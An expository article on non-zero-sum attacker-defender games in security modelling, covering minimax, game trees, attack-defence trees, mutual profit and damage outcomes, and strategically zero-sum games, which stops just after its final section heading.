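# Attacker-defender games that are not zero-sum: how security models treat outcomes where both sides profit or both are damaged

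## Attackers, defenders and win-or-lose games

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a security problem in which one player, the attacker, wants to break into, damage or exploit something, and another, the defender, wants to prevent it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two working systems that use such models. ARMOR helped police at Los Angeles International Airport place checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS helped the US Federal Air Marshals Service choose which flights should carry armed marshals.

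The simplest models are zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Many security problems do not fit that description. A company may buy its stolen files back from an intruder, and both may prefer the deal to no deal. A burglar may fail to open a safe and still wreck the office. Non-zero-sum games can represent such outcomes. Their theory grew out of the zero-sum case, and several of its main ideas replace properties that only zero-sum games have.

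### Payoffs, tables and equilibrium

Each player in a game has a set of strategies, which are complete plans of action, and each pair of strategies leads to an outcome. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes depend on chance, payoffs must also measure how strongly the player prefers one outcome to another, because players then compare average payoffs. Payoffs need not be money. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, warns that even game theorists sometimes assume, without grounds, that players care only about their own money. So whether a game is zero-sum depends on what the two players want, and knowing who ends up with the money is not enough to decide it.

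If each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, a payoff table can describe the whole game. Suppose a defender has two servers and one guard. The attacker can attack one server and succeeds only if the guard is at the other. Server A is worth 3 to the attacker and server B is worth 1, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Each cell lists the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second.

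| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries A** | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| **Attacker tries B** | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker tries A and the defender guards A, the attacker would do better to switch to B. The defender would then switch to guarding B, the attacker would go back to A, and the defender would go back to guarding A, which returns them to the cell where they started.

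The solution is to let the players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a random draw picks the action. Suppose the defender guards A with probability 3/4. The attacker then expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from trying A and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from trying B, so the attacker cannot gain by changing plan. Suppose also that the attacker tries A with probability 1/4. The defender then expects to lose 3/4 whichever server is guarded. These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker usually tries B, the less valuable server, which is reasonable given that the defender usually guards A. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

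### The minimax theorem

The number 3/4 turned up on both sides of that calculation, and this was no accident. Write $U(\alpha,\delta)$ for the attacker's average payoff when the attacker uses the mixed strategy $\alpha$ and the defender uses $\delta$. A cautious attacker assumes that the defender will find the most damaging reply, and picks the mix that does best under that assumption. A cautious defender reasons the same way and picks a minimax strategy, the one that holds the attacker's best achievable payoff as low as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game these two calculations meet:

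$$\max_{\alpha}\min_{\delta}U(\alpha,\delta)=\min_{\delta}\max_{\alpha}U(\alpha,\delta)=v.$$

The most the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker. This number $v$ is the value of the game. The left side cannot exceed the right, because the attacker cannot guarantee more than the defender can hold them to. The theorem proves that the left side is not smaller either.

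A defender may also look for a maximin strategy, which maximizes its own guaranteed payoff. In a zero-sum game this is the same as finding a minimax strategy, because every point the attacker loses goes to the defender. The same is true when the two payoffs add up to a fixed number other than zero, and Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, treats these constant-sum games as effectively equivalent to zero-sum games. Win-or-lose games, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, are constant-sum.

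Conitzer explains why the value $v$ is a sensible prediction for experienced players who meet repeatedly. An attacker who averages less than $v$ should switch to the cautious mix, which guarantees at least $v$. If the attacker averages more than $v$, the defender should switch to its own cautious mix, which limits the attacker's average to at most $v$.

Because a two-person zero-sum game has a value, a defender also never has to guess which of several equilibria the attacker has in mind, a problem that can arise in other games. In *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950), Nash observed that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, which need not be true in general. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the strategies are also interchangeable, so the attacker's strategy from one equilibrium and the defender's from another form an equilibrium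 with the same payoffs. This is because the attacker's strategy guarantees at least $v$ and the defender's allows at most $v$, so together they produce exactly $v$ and neither player can improve on it.

Moving first does no harm either, provided the first mover may randomise. If the defender of the two servers announces that the guard will always stand at A, the attacker takes B and gains 1; if the guard will always stand at B, the attacker takes A and gains 3. But the defender can announce that the guard will stand at A with probability 3/4 and at B with probability 1/4, and still lose only 3/4 on average, as long as the attacker does not learn the result of the draw. Publishing these probabilities brings no advantage, because a defender who commits to a mix has to expect the attacker's best reply, and the minimax strategy already prepares for that reply. Conitzer notes that the best mixed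 strategies to commit to in a zero-sum game are the minimax strategies.

These strategies can be found by linear programming, a routine method for maximising or minimising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. For the two servers, let $p$ be the probability that the guard stands at A. The defender minimises $v$ subject to $3(1-p)\le v$ and $p\le v$, which gives $p=3/4$ and $v=3/4$. Larger games add more inequalities of the same kind. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) applies the method to a contest between firms, using one linear program to find both a firm's best mixed commitment and a mixed Nash equilibrium.

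The theorem still holds in some games where the payoff of a mixed strategy differs from the average payoff of the strategies it combines. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017) study a defender who picks one of two programs to process a secret number and an attacker who picks an input and sees the output. In their small example, the output reveals the secret completely if the choices match and reveals nothing otherwise. Hiding which program ran makes the output harder to interpret, so randomising can reduce the leak below the average of the two programs' leaks. Alvim and colleagues show that a zero-sum game of this type still has a value and an equilibrium.

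### Looking ahead in a game tree

The guard and the intruder each chose without knowing the other's choice. Often, though, one side moves first, and the other sees the move before replying. A game tree represents this order of play. Each branching point belongs to one player, the branches are that player's options, and the payoffs appear at the ends of the final branches.

When players see all earlier moves, a game tree can be solved by backward induction, which works from the ends of the tree towards the start. Bonanno illustrates it with a game in which two players take turns naming a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. A player who faces a total of 89 is in a losing position, because any number brings the total to between 90 and 99 and the opponent can then reach 100. A player who faces 78 is also in a losing position, because the opponent can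 always bring the total to 89. Continuing in steps of eleven gives the other losing totals, which are 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 and 1. The first player can therefore win by naming 1 and then answering every number $n$ with $11-n$.

The same reasoning proves that in every finite two-player win-or-lose game where the players see all earlier moves, one of them has a winning strategy. We label each end of the game tree with its winner, then work backwards. Each branching point gets the label of the player who moves there if at least one option leads to a point with that player's label, and the opponent's label otherwise. The label at the start of the tree shows which player can force a win. Neither player needs to randomise. Randomising mattered for the servers only because neither player could see the other's choice.

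Outside win-or-lose games, looking ahead also exposes empty threats. In Bonanno's example, a monopolist earns $5 million if a newcomer stays out of its market, and the newcomer can earn $1 million elsewhere. If the newcomer enters, the monopolist can start a price war that leaves both with nothing, or share the market so that each earns $2 million. If we treat the newcomer as the attacker and list its payoff first, in millions of dollars, the possible outcomes are (1, 5) for staying out, (0, 0) for a price war and (2, 2) for sharing.

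This game has a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out because the monopolist plans to fight. Entering would lower the newcomer's payoff from 1 to 0. As long as the newcomer stays out, the plan doesn't reduce the monopolist's payoff, because the monopolist never has to carry it out. But if the newcomer did enter, the monopolist would share, because sharing would give it 2 and fighting would give it 0.

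A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision and could be played as a game by itself. The players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those the players do not expect to reach. Only entering and sharing meets this requirement. When players see every earlier move, backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. The concept also applies to trees with some hidden moves. To solve these, one finds a Nash equilibrium of each smallest subgame, replaces the subgame with the payoffs from that equilibrium, and repeats the procedure on the remaining tree.

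### Attack-defence trees

Security engineers use another sort of tree, the attack tree, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. It breaks the attacker's goal, at the top, into the smaller goals that would achieve it, down to basic steps such as stealing a key. Smaller goals are joined by "or" if any one of them is enough, and by "and" if the attacker needs all of them.

Attack trees leave out the defender. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) extends them so that any goal can have a countermeasure, and any countermeasure can itself be countered. In the paper's example, a data centre hires a security guard. The attacker can bribe the guard, steal the guard's keys, or overpower the guard, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. The data centre can counter all of these attacks with remotely monitored video cameras.

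A smaller tree is enough to show how the evaluation works. It comes from Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010), in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*. The attacker needs two steps, E and F, and the defender has one step, G, that stops them. An assignment marks each basic step as true if the player carries it out and false if not. An "and" is true when all its parts are true, an "or" when at least one is, and a goal with a countermeasure is true when the goal is true and the countermeasure is false. The tree therefore amounts to the formula

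$$(E \land F)\land \lnot G,$$

that is, E and F and not G. Suppose the attacker carries out both steps.

| E | F | G | E and F | Whole tree | Payoffs (attacker, defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | (1, 0) |
| true | true | true | true | false | (0, 1) |

This true-or-false reading shows only whether an attack is feasible. If an attacker must open three doors with the same key, the number of doors doesn't affect feasibility, though it would affect how long the break-in takes. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) keeps the basic set-up, in which each side chooses which basic steps to activate. A string such as 011 means that the attacker took the second and third steps but not the first.

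### Turning trees into games

The 2010 paper connects these trees to games with only two outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Game theorists would call them binary zero-sum games, in the broad sense that the payoffs always add up to the same number. To turn an attack-defence tree into such a game, Kordy and colleagues replace each part of the tree with a move:

- A basic step becomes a choice for its owner between carrying it out, which wins, and skipping it, which loses.
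- An "or" becomes a choice for the same player, who needs only one good option.
- An "and" becomes a choice for the opponent. A player can succeed in every part exactly when the opponent cannot pick a part where that player fails.
- A countermeasure becomes an extra option for the opponent, who can either use it or leave the original goal to be decided on its own.

The rule for "and" is the least obvious, because game trees have no direct way to require several things at once. Applying the rules to E, F and G gives the game below, which leaves out some single-option dummy moves that the full translation inserts so that the players strictly alternate.

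| Defender's first choice | What happens next | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Forgo the countermeasure | The defender picks E or F as the step to test, and the attacker carries it out or skips it | (1, 0) if the attacker carries it out, (0, 1) if not |
| Use the countermeasure | The defender carries out G or skips it | (0, 1) if the defender carries it out, (1, 0) if not |

Backward induction solves the game. If the defender forgoes the countermeasure, the attacker will carry out whichever step the defender tests, and the defender will lose. The defender therefore uses the countermeasure, carries out G and wins. The tree gives the same answer, since G stops the attack whatever the attacker does. The order of moves is a logical device and does not represent the order of events in a real break-in, where the defender would not ask the burglar to demonstrate a step.

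Games can also be translated into trees. A player's decision becomes an "or" over the available options, and the countermeasure to each option is everything the opponent could do next. Trees built this way contain no "and", so in the true-or-false reading "and" is convenient but adds no expressive power. Translating a tree into a game and back does not generally restore the original tree. Under both translations, however, a player has a strategy that guarantees a win in the game exactly when that player has an assignment that guarantees success in the tree.

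Bonanno's theorem about win-or-lose games then applies to attack-defence trees, so one side can always force success. The same result follows more directly from the fact that basic steps are free and taking another never turns a player's success into failure. Each side may as well take every step it can, and the tree then determines who wins.

Kordy and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for every attack-defence tree, every assignment of true and false to the basic steps makes exactly one of the two players successful. This follows directly from how they define success: the owner of the goal at the top succeeds if the goal comes out true, and the opponent succeeds if it comes out false. The defender's success therefore means only that the attack failed. They proposed two further outcomes for future work.

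## What it means for both sides to profit or both to be damaged

The two further outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Kordy and colleagues suggested that (1, 1) could stand for a case where both sides profit, for example because the attacker buys its goal from the defender. In their reading of (0, 0), the attack fails but the attempt harms the defender in some way. Melissen (2013), in *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis*, repeated the proposal and again left it for future work. If each player can only succeed or fail, there are four possible outcomes:

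| | Defender succeeds | Defender fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker succeeds** | (1, 1): the attacker buys what it wanted | (1, 0): the attack works |
| **Attacker fails** | (0, 1): the attack fails harmlessly | (0, 0): the attack fails but does damage |

### Why one truth value is not enough

The trees in the 2010 paper cannot represent (1, 1) or (0, 0), because the single truth value at the top determines both players' scores. Suppose the goal at the top is to empty a safe. A burglar who wrecks the office but never opens the safe leaves the goal false, so the defender scores 1 despite the damage. If the defender sells the contents, the goal is true and the defender scores 0, even if the price was good. Adding more steps doesn't help, because a larger tree still has only one value at the top.

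The model needs a separate value for each player. Logicians made this change in Boolean games, where each player controls some true-or-false variables and wants a certain formula to be true. In the original version, the second player's goal was the negation of the first player's. In *Boolean games revisited*, Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues instead give each player a separate formula. In one of their examples, one player controls $a$, the other controls $b$, and both want $a$ to be true and $b$ false. They both win if that happens and both lose otherwise.

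The same approach works for the burglary. Let E mean that the attacker breaks into the office, F that the attacker drills the safe, and G that the defender has fitted a lock that defeats the drill. Add two steps for a sale: the attacker pays (S) and the defender hands over the contents (T). The attacker wants the contents by either route. The defender wants an undamaged office and wants payment for anything it hands over. Their goals are

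$$\varphi_A=(E\land F\land\lnot G)\lor T,\qquad \varphi_D=\lnot E\land(S\lor\lnot T).$$

If neither side does anything, the outcome is (0, 1), with the attacker's result first. E and F together give (1, 0). Adding G changes this to (0, 0), because the safe holds but the office is still wrecked. S and T without a break-in give (1, 1).

### Three separate changes

A realistic model changes the win-or-lose model in three ways that are easy to confuse: it adds the outcomes (1, 1) and (0, 0), lets payoffs take more than two values, and lets the sum of the payoffs vary.

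With (1, 1) and (0, 0) added, the sum is no longer constant, since the four outcomes add up to 2, 1, 1 and 0, but each player's payoff is still either 1 or 0. In the burglary, the attacker scores 1 for a purchase at any price, because its goal doesn't include the price. A binary payoff also can't show that a successful attack cost more than the loot was worth. Melissen points out that such costs affect whether a system counts as secure. An attacker has no incentive to attack if the attack costs more than it brings in, and a defender has no incentive to prevent an attack if prevention costs more than the damage.

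Payoffs with more than two values can record these costs, but they don't necessarily make a game non-zero-sum. The game with two servers and one guard was zero-sum even though the attacker's payoffs were 3, 1 and 0. Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang observe in *Compact preference representation for Boolean games* that giving each player a separate formula is enough to remove the zero-sum restriction, whereas going beyond binary preferences requires additional formal tools.

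Two players' interests can be completely opposed even when the sum of their payoffs varies. Suppose a laptop is worth 1 to a thief and 5 to its owner. The payoffs to the thief and the owner are (0, 0) if the thief leaves it alone and (1, −5) if the thief takes it. The theft lowers the sum from 0 to −4, but the two still rank the outcomes in opposite order.

In *Automating Cyber Defence Responses using Attack-Defence Trees and Game Theory*, Jhawar, Mauw and Zakiuddin criticise the 2010 paper for its binary payoffs and use larger numbers instead. In their example, an attacker has two ways to gain full control of a file server, and the defender has three ways to respond.

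| | Block or stop vulnerable services | Manage memory adaptively | Change access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack through file transfer** | (4, 5) | (6, 4) | (5, 3) |
| **Attack through remote login** | (3, 3) | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |

The sums run from 6 to 12, so the game is not zero-sum. Every payoff is positive, but this does not mean that both sides profit from every attack. Jhawar and colleagues start from arbitrary payoffs and use the attacker's payoff to measure how much work the defender has to do. The attacker gets 7 in a cell where the defence stops the attack, because that defence takes a lot of work. The table also has no outcome in which the attacker leaves the server alone, so we can't tell whether either side gained or lost from the attack.

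### Profit and damage need a reference outcome

A positive payoff does not by itself mean that a player profits, because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. If we add 10 to all of one player's payoffs, or multiply them all by 5, that player's preferences stay the same, including preferences between gambles. Tewolde (2021, *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*) cites an argument by Peter Hammond that preferences determine payoffs only up to changes of this kind. Adding 10 to every payoff in a game therefore turns the pair (−2, −3) into (8, 7) without changing what the players want.

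Comparisons between outcomes do survive. Suppose we replace a player's payoff $u$ by $u'=ku+c$, where $k$ is positive. For any two outcomes $x$ and $r$,

$$u'(x)-u'(r)=k\,[u(x)-u(r)],$$

so the player prefers $x$ to $r$ on the new scale exactly when it did on the old one. This is true even if the two players' scales change in different ways.

Profit and damage can therefore be defined by comparison with a chosen reference outcome $r$, such as no attack. Write $u_A$ for the attacker's payoff and $u_D$ for the defender's. An outcome $x$ is a mutual profit if

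$$u_A(x)>u_A(r)\quad\text{and}\quad u_D(x)>u_D(r),$$

and a mutual damage if both inequalities point the other way. Economists use a similar test called Pareto comparison. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if at least one player prefers it and neither player is worse off. Mutual profit is slightly more demanding, because both players have to gain.

Under this definition, both players in a binary game can gain only if the reference outcome is (0, 0), and both can lose only if it is (1, 1), so no single reference outcome allows both mutual profit and mutual damage. In the burglary, the natural reference is that nobody does anything, which gives (0, 1). Selling the contents raises the attacker's payoff to 1 but leaves the defender's at 1, although a real seller may be better off than before. Each player needs at least three payoff levels: one for the reference outcome, one for something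 better and one for something worse.

Equilibrium analysis cannot replace this comparison. Tewolde also considers adding a different constant to a player's payoffs for each choice the opponent makes. This never affects the player's best response, because the player cannot control which constant applies, but it can reverse a preference that both players share. In an example from Melissen's thesis, two competitors, Alice and Bob, each send the other either useful or useless information. Receiving useful information is worth €5,000, and giving it away costs €1,000.

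| | Bob sends useful information | Bob sends useless information |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice sends useful information** | (4000, 4000) | (−1000, 5000) |
| **Alice sends useless information** | (5000, −1000) | (0, 0) |

Each player does better by sending useless information, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the useful exchange to the useless one. If we add 5,000 to each player's payoff whenever the *other* player sends useless information, the useful exchange still gives (4000, 4000), but the useless one now gives (5000, 5000). The best replies and the equilibrium are unchanged, but both players now prefer that equilibrium to the useful exchange, so knowing how players will behave is not enough to tell whether they profit.

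### Four cases

The table below applies the definitions to a purchase, a ransom, a caught intruder and a failed burglary. The figures for the purchase, the ransom and the burglary are illustrative and in thousands of dollars. The payoffs for the caught intruder come from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), with the reward for an undetected violation set to 1.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Reference outcome | Result |
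|---|---|---|---|
| Defender sells a document | (4, 2) | No contact: (0, 0) | Mutual profit |
| Defender pays a ransom | (3, −5) | Refusing to pay: (−1, −10) | Mutual profit |
| Defender pays a ransom | (3, −5) | No attack: (0, 0) | Attacker gains, defender loses |
| Defender catches an intruder | (−b, −a) | Legal behaviour: (0, 0) | Mutual damage if a and b are positive |
| Burglar fails but wrecks the office | (−2, −4) | No attack: (0, 0) | Mutual damage |

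In the purchase, the attacker pays the defender 3 for a document worth 7 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. Both end up better off than they would have been without any contact, and the same is true at any price between 1 and 7.

Whether a ransom payment benefits both sides depends on the reference outcome. In the ransom example, the attacker spends 1 on the attack, and the defender pays a ransom of 4 and loses another 1 through disruption. Once the attack has happened, both prefer payment to refusal, so they can bargain, but the defender would still have preferred no attack. Two people may therefore agree on every payoff, yet one may call the payment good for both sides and the other a loss for the victim, because they are using different reference outcomes.

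Von Stengel's model concerns an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspectee who may break the rules, for example by diverting nuclear material. Legal behaviour gives both players 0. An undetected violation gives the inspectee 1 and the inspector $-1$. If the inspector catches a violation, the inspectee loses $b$ and the inspector loses $a$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ is at least 0. A caught violation therefore leaves both players worse off than legal behaviour, unless $b=0$, in which case only the inspector is worse off. The inspector would rather catch a violation than miss it, but would most like there to be none, because a violation means the inspection regime has failed to deter. Michael Maschler introduced this idea in the 1960s.

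Von Stengel also analyses a zero-sum version, in which the inspectee's penalty counts as the inspector's gain. If the penalty is positive, this inspector prefers catching a violator to seeing the rules obeyed. That preference might suit an agency funded by fines, but it doesn't suit one whose purpose is to prevent violations.

The failed burglary comes closest to the proposed (0, 0), but this binary label records that the attacker missed its goal, not whether it would have been better off staying at home. In the table, the burglar spent 2 on the attempt. If the attempt had been free, only the defender would have been worse off than with no attack, and a burglar who enjoyed wrecking the office might have come out ahead.

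### Splitting a game into common and opposed interests

The comparisons so far show whether both sides gain or lose, but they don't measure how far their interests overlap. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, do this by splitting the game in two. Let $A$ be the table of the attacker's payoffs and $B$ the table of the defender's. Then

$$(A,B)=\left(\frac{A+B}{2},\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{A-B}{2},\frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

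The first term gives both players the average of their payoffs in each cell, so their interests coincide in that part of the game. The second term is a zero-sum game in which one player gains half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount. Every two-player game can be split this way using only addition, subtraction and halving.

In the earlier example, a document is worth 7 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. The attacker either offers to buy it for 3 or breaks in, which costs the attacker 2 and does 4 in damage. The defender either receives visitors or pays 2 for guards, who turn away buyers and stop burglars from taking the document. A payoff of zero represents no contact and no guards.

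| | Defender receives visitors | Defender posts guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker offers to buy** | (4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1) | (0, −2) = (−1, −1) + (1, −1) |
| **Attacker breaks in** | (5, −5) = (0, 0) + (5, −5) | (−2, −6) = (−4, −4) + (2, −2) |

The payoffs in the successful theft are entirely opposed, because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The failed break-in has a large negative common part because both sides lose. Its opposed part is positive for the attacker, who loses only 2 while the defender loses 6.

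If $c$ is the common part of a cell and $d$ is the attacker's opposed part, the attacker receives $c+d$ and the defender receives $c-d$. With the reference outcome at (0, 0), both profit when $c>|d|$ and both are damaged when $c<-|d|$. Both sides profit from the sale because 3 is greater than 1, and the failed break-in damages both because −4 is less than −2. If $c$ is positive but smaller than $|d|$, one player still loses.

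Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate a settlement for players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other. They add the minimax value of the opposed part to the best payoff in the common part. Here the best common payoff is 3. In the opposed game, the attacker does better by breaking in whatever the defender does, and guards then limit the attacker's payoff to 2. The settlement is (3 + 2, 3 − 2), or (5, 1). The defender still sells the document, but for 2 instead of 3, because the attacker could do more harm by breaking in than it would suffer. For a zero-sum game, this method gives the ordinary minimax value.

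*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) develops a related split, in which one part depends on the average of the two players' payoffs and another on their difference. It first separates out the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's choice. This helps in studying incentives, but the separated part can determine whether both sides profit, as it did for Alice and Bob.

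The main objection to splitting payoffs into averages and differences is that it requires a common unit. Suppose we multiply all the defender's payoffs by 3. The defender's preferences are the same, and so are the equilibria. But the sale becomes

$$(4,6)=(5,5)+(-1,1),$$

so the attacker, who was ahead in the opposed part, is now behind. The theft becomes (5, −15), which splits into (−5, −5) and (10, −10), and is no longer purely opposed. The sale is still a mutual profit and the failed break-in is still a mutual damage, because those verdicts compare each player only with itself. The *sizes* of the common and opposed parts depend on how many units of the defender's payoff we treat as equal to one unit of the attacker's.

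Kalai and Kalai supply the exchange rate by assuming that both players measure payoffs in money, so that $x$ dollars gives a payoff of $x$. As they explain in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), this approach requires players who can make binding agreements with side payments and who are neutral about risk. Two companies negotiating over a modest sum may come close to meeting these conditions. But a company facing a loss that would bankrupt it is unlikely to be neutral about risk, and few attackers can offer an enforceable contract. If the attacker wants revenge or state secrets, there may be no sensible exchange rate between its gains and the defender's losses.

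## Games that are not zero-sum but behave as if they were

Sometimes the sum of the payoffs varies only because the two players use different scales. In the laptop example, dividing the owner's payoffs by 5 turns the theft from (1, −5) into (1, −1), which makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's preferences. Other games stay non-zero-sum on every scale but have the same equilibrium strategies as some zero-sum game, although the players' payoffs differ.

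### Strict competition

A two-player game is strictly competitive if every change of strategies that raises one player's average payoff lowers the other's, and every change that leaves one player's payoff the same also leaves the other's unchanged. This must hold for mixed strategies, and when both players change at once. The players in such a game therefore can't both profit or both be damaged, whichever outcome we compare against.

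The definition never mentions sums, so the class might seem much wider than zero-sum games. Robert Aumann stated in 1987 that it is not, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, could find no published proof and supplied two. Let $A$ and $B$ again be the attacker's and the defender's payoff tables, and let $J$ be a table of the same size filled with ones. Their theorem implies that a strictly competitive game must satisfy

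$$B=-\lambda A+\mu J,$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and $\mu$ can be any number. The defender's payoff is the attacker's with its sign reversed, then rescaled and shifted by a constant. Undoing the rescaling and the shift gives a zero-sum game.

One of the proofs compares the attacker's gains with the defender's losses. We leave aside games in which every outcome is equally good, and rescale both gains and losses to run from 0 to 1. The attacker's best outcome must be the defender's worst, and vice versa, so gain and loss are equal at both extremes. Suppose they differ somewhere else, and take the cell with the largest gap between them. The players can mix strategies between the two extremes to give the attacker the same average gain as in that cell. Strict competition then requires the same average loss, so the average gap must equal the largest gap. But the average includes an extreme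 outcome with no gap, so it must be smaller than the largest gap. This contradiction means that gain and loss are equal in every cell.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the result beyond finite tables. It also warns that two players can rank a game's pure outcomes in opposite order without the game being strictly competitive once they randomise. The earlier example of two servers and one guard shows this if losing server A lowers the defender's payoff by 10 instead of 3.

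| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries A** | (0, 0) | (3, −10) |
| **Attacker tries B** | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The attacker prefers taking A to taking B, and taking B to taking nothing. The defender ranks these outcomes in the opposite order. If the attacker always tries A and the defender guards it with probability 3/4, the average payoffs are 0.75 for the attacker and −2.5 for the defender. Both would do better if the attacker took B while the defender guarded A, which gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1. The game is therefore not strictly competitive, so no rescaling of the players' payoffs can make it zero-sum.

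### Amounts that a player cannot control

This game still has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game. We can construct that zero-sum game by adding to each player's payoff an amount that depends only on the opponent's choice, as we did for Alice and Bob. This doesn't change either player's incentives, because the added amount is the same whichever option the player chooses.

Suppose the attacker receives an extra amount $h(d)$ whenever the defender chooses action $d$. Against a defender who uses the mixed strategy $\delta$, the extra amount averages $\sum_d \delta(d)h(d)$, whatever the attacker does. It cancels when the attacker compares any two strategies $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$:

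$$U'(\alpha,\delta)-U'(\alpha',\delta)=U(\alpha,\delta)-U(\alpha',\delta).$$

Here $U$ is the attacker's average payoff before the change and $U'$ is the average afterwards. The same holds when the defender's payoffs change by amounts that depend only on the attacker's action.

Tewolde proves that, among changes that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff, only such additions combined with positive rescaling preserve best responses in every game. The function may differ from cell to cell.

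Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, used this idea to define a wider class of games. They call two games strategically equivalent if, against every mixed strategy of the opponent, each player ranks its own mixed strategies in the same way in both. As Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*, explain, this happens exactly when positive rescaling and additions that depend only on the opponent's action turn one game into the other. A game is strategically zero-sum if it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The test is whether there are positive numbers $u$ and $v$ such that

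$$uA+vB=U+V.$$

$A$ and $B$ are the payoff tables, with a row for each of the attacker's actions and a column for each of the defender's. The other two matrices have the same layout:

- $U$ has identical columns, so each entry depends only on the attacker's action.
- $V$ has identical rows, so each entry depends only on the defender's action.

The numbers $u$ and $v$ put the two players' payoffs on a common scale. If the condition holds, we can replace the attacker's payoff with $uA-V$ and the defender's with $vB-U$. These new payoffs add up to zero, and the amount subtracted from each player's payoff depends only on the other player's choice. Strictly competitive games satisfy the condition with $u=\lambda$ and $v=1$, because the weighted sum $uA+vB$ is then the same in every cell.

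The revised server game passes with $u=11$ and $v=4$:

$$11\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+4\begin{pmatrix}0&-10\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\7&7\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-7\\0&-7\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the equivalent zero-sum game, the attacker's payoffs are

$$11A-V=\begin{pmatrix}0&40\\11&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both games have the same equilibrium, in which the defender guards A with probability 3/4 and the attacker tries it with probability 1/11.

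### What equivalence preserves

Because strategically equivalent games have the same equilibria, linear programming can find the equilibrium strategies of a strategically zero-sum game. Its equilibria are also interchangeable, as in zero-sum games. *Interconnected Contests* (2025) converts a contest over several battlefields into a constant-sum game to prove that the contest's equilibria are interchangeable.

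Some results about learning also carry over. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) studies methods in which players repeatedly adjust their mixed strategies in response to outcomes. With suitable learning rates, players in a strategically zero-sum game make the same adjustments as they would in a hidden zero-sum game, so the known guarantees of convergence to equilibrium still apply.

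Moulin and Vial asked whether players could do better by coordinating their random choices, for instance through a mediator who draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player. An equilibrium is completely mixed if both players use all their actions with positive probability. Moulin and Vial showed that, for a large family of such coordination schemes, strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which coordination cannot improve on any completely mixed equilibrium.

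Equivalence does not preserve payoffs. The zero-sum version of the server game has a value of 10, but in the original game's equilibrium the attacker averages 3/4 and the defender −10/11. Different equilibria of the original game can also give different payoffs. In an extreme case, each player's payoff depends only on the other's action, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, however good or bad the payoffs.

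The defender's most cautious strategy can also differ between equivalent games. In the original server game, this maximin strategy guards A with probability 10/11, which limits the average loss to 10/11 whatever the attacker does. The defender's equilibrium strategy gives the same average loss if the attacker also plays the equilibrium, but the loss rises to 2.5 if the attacker always tries A. In the zero-sum version, the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same, and guard A with probability 3/4.

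*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses other games in which equilibrium play earns a player no more than they could guarantee themselves. John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable and defended maximin play in them. Aumann wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that cautious play can be strictly better for both players than equilibrium play. For any game in which each player has at least three actions, and any equilibrium in which both randomise, there is a strategically equivalent game where the equilibrium payoffs are the same but both players would earn more by using maximin strategies. This holds even if the original game is zero-sum, as rock-paper-scissors is. A defender can therefore use an equivalent zero-sum game to find equilibrium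 strategies, but not to decide whether playing one is wise against an opponent who may not do the same.

### Paying to attack and paying to defend

Security problems are often not zero-sum because attack and defence both cost money. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) shows that these costs need not change the strategic problem.

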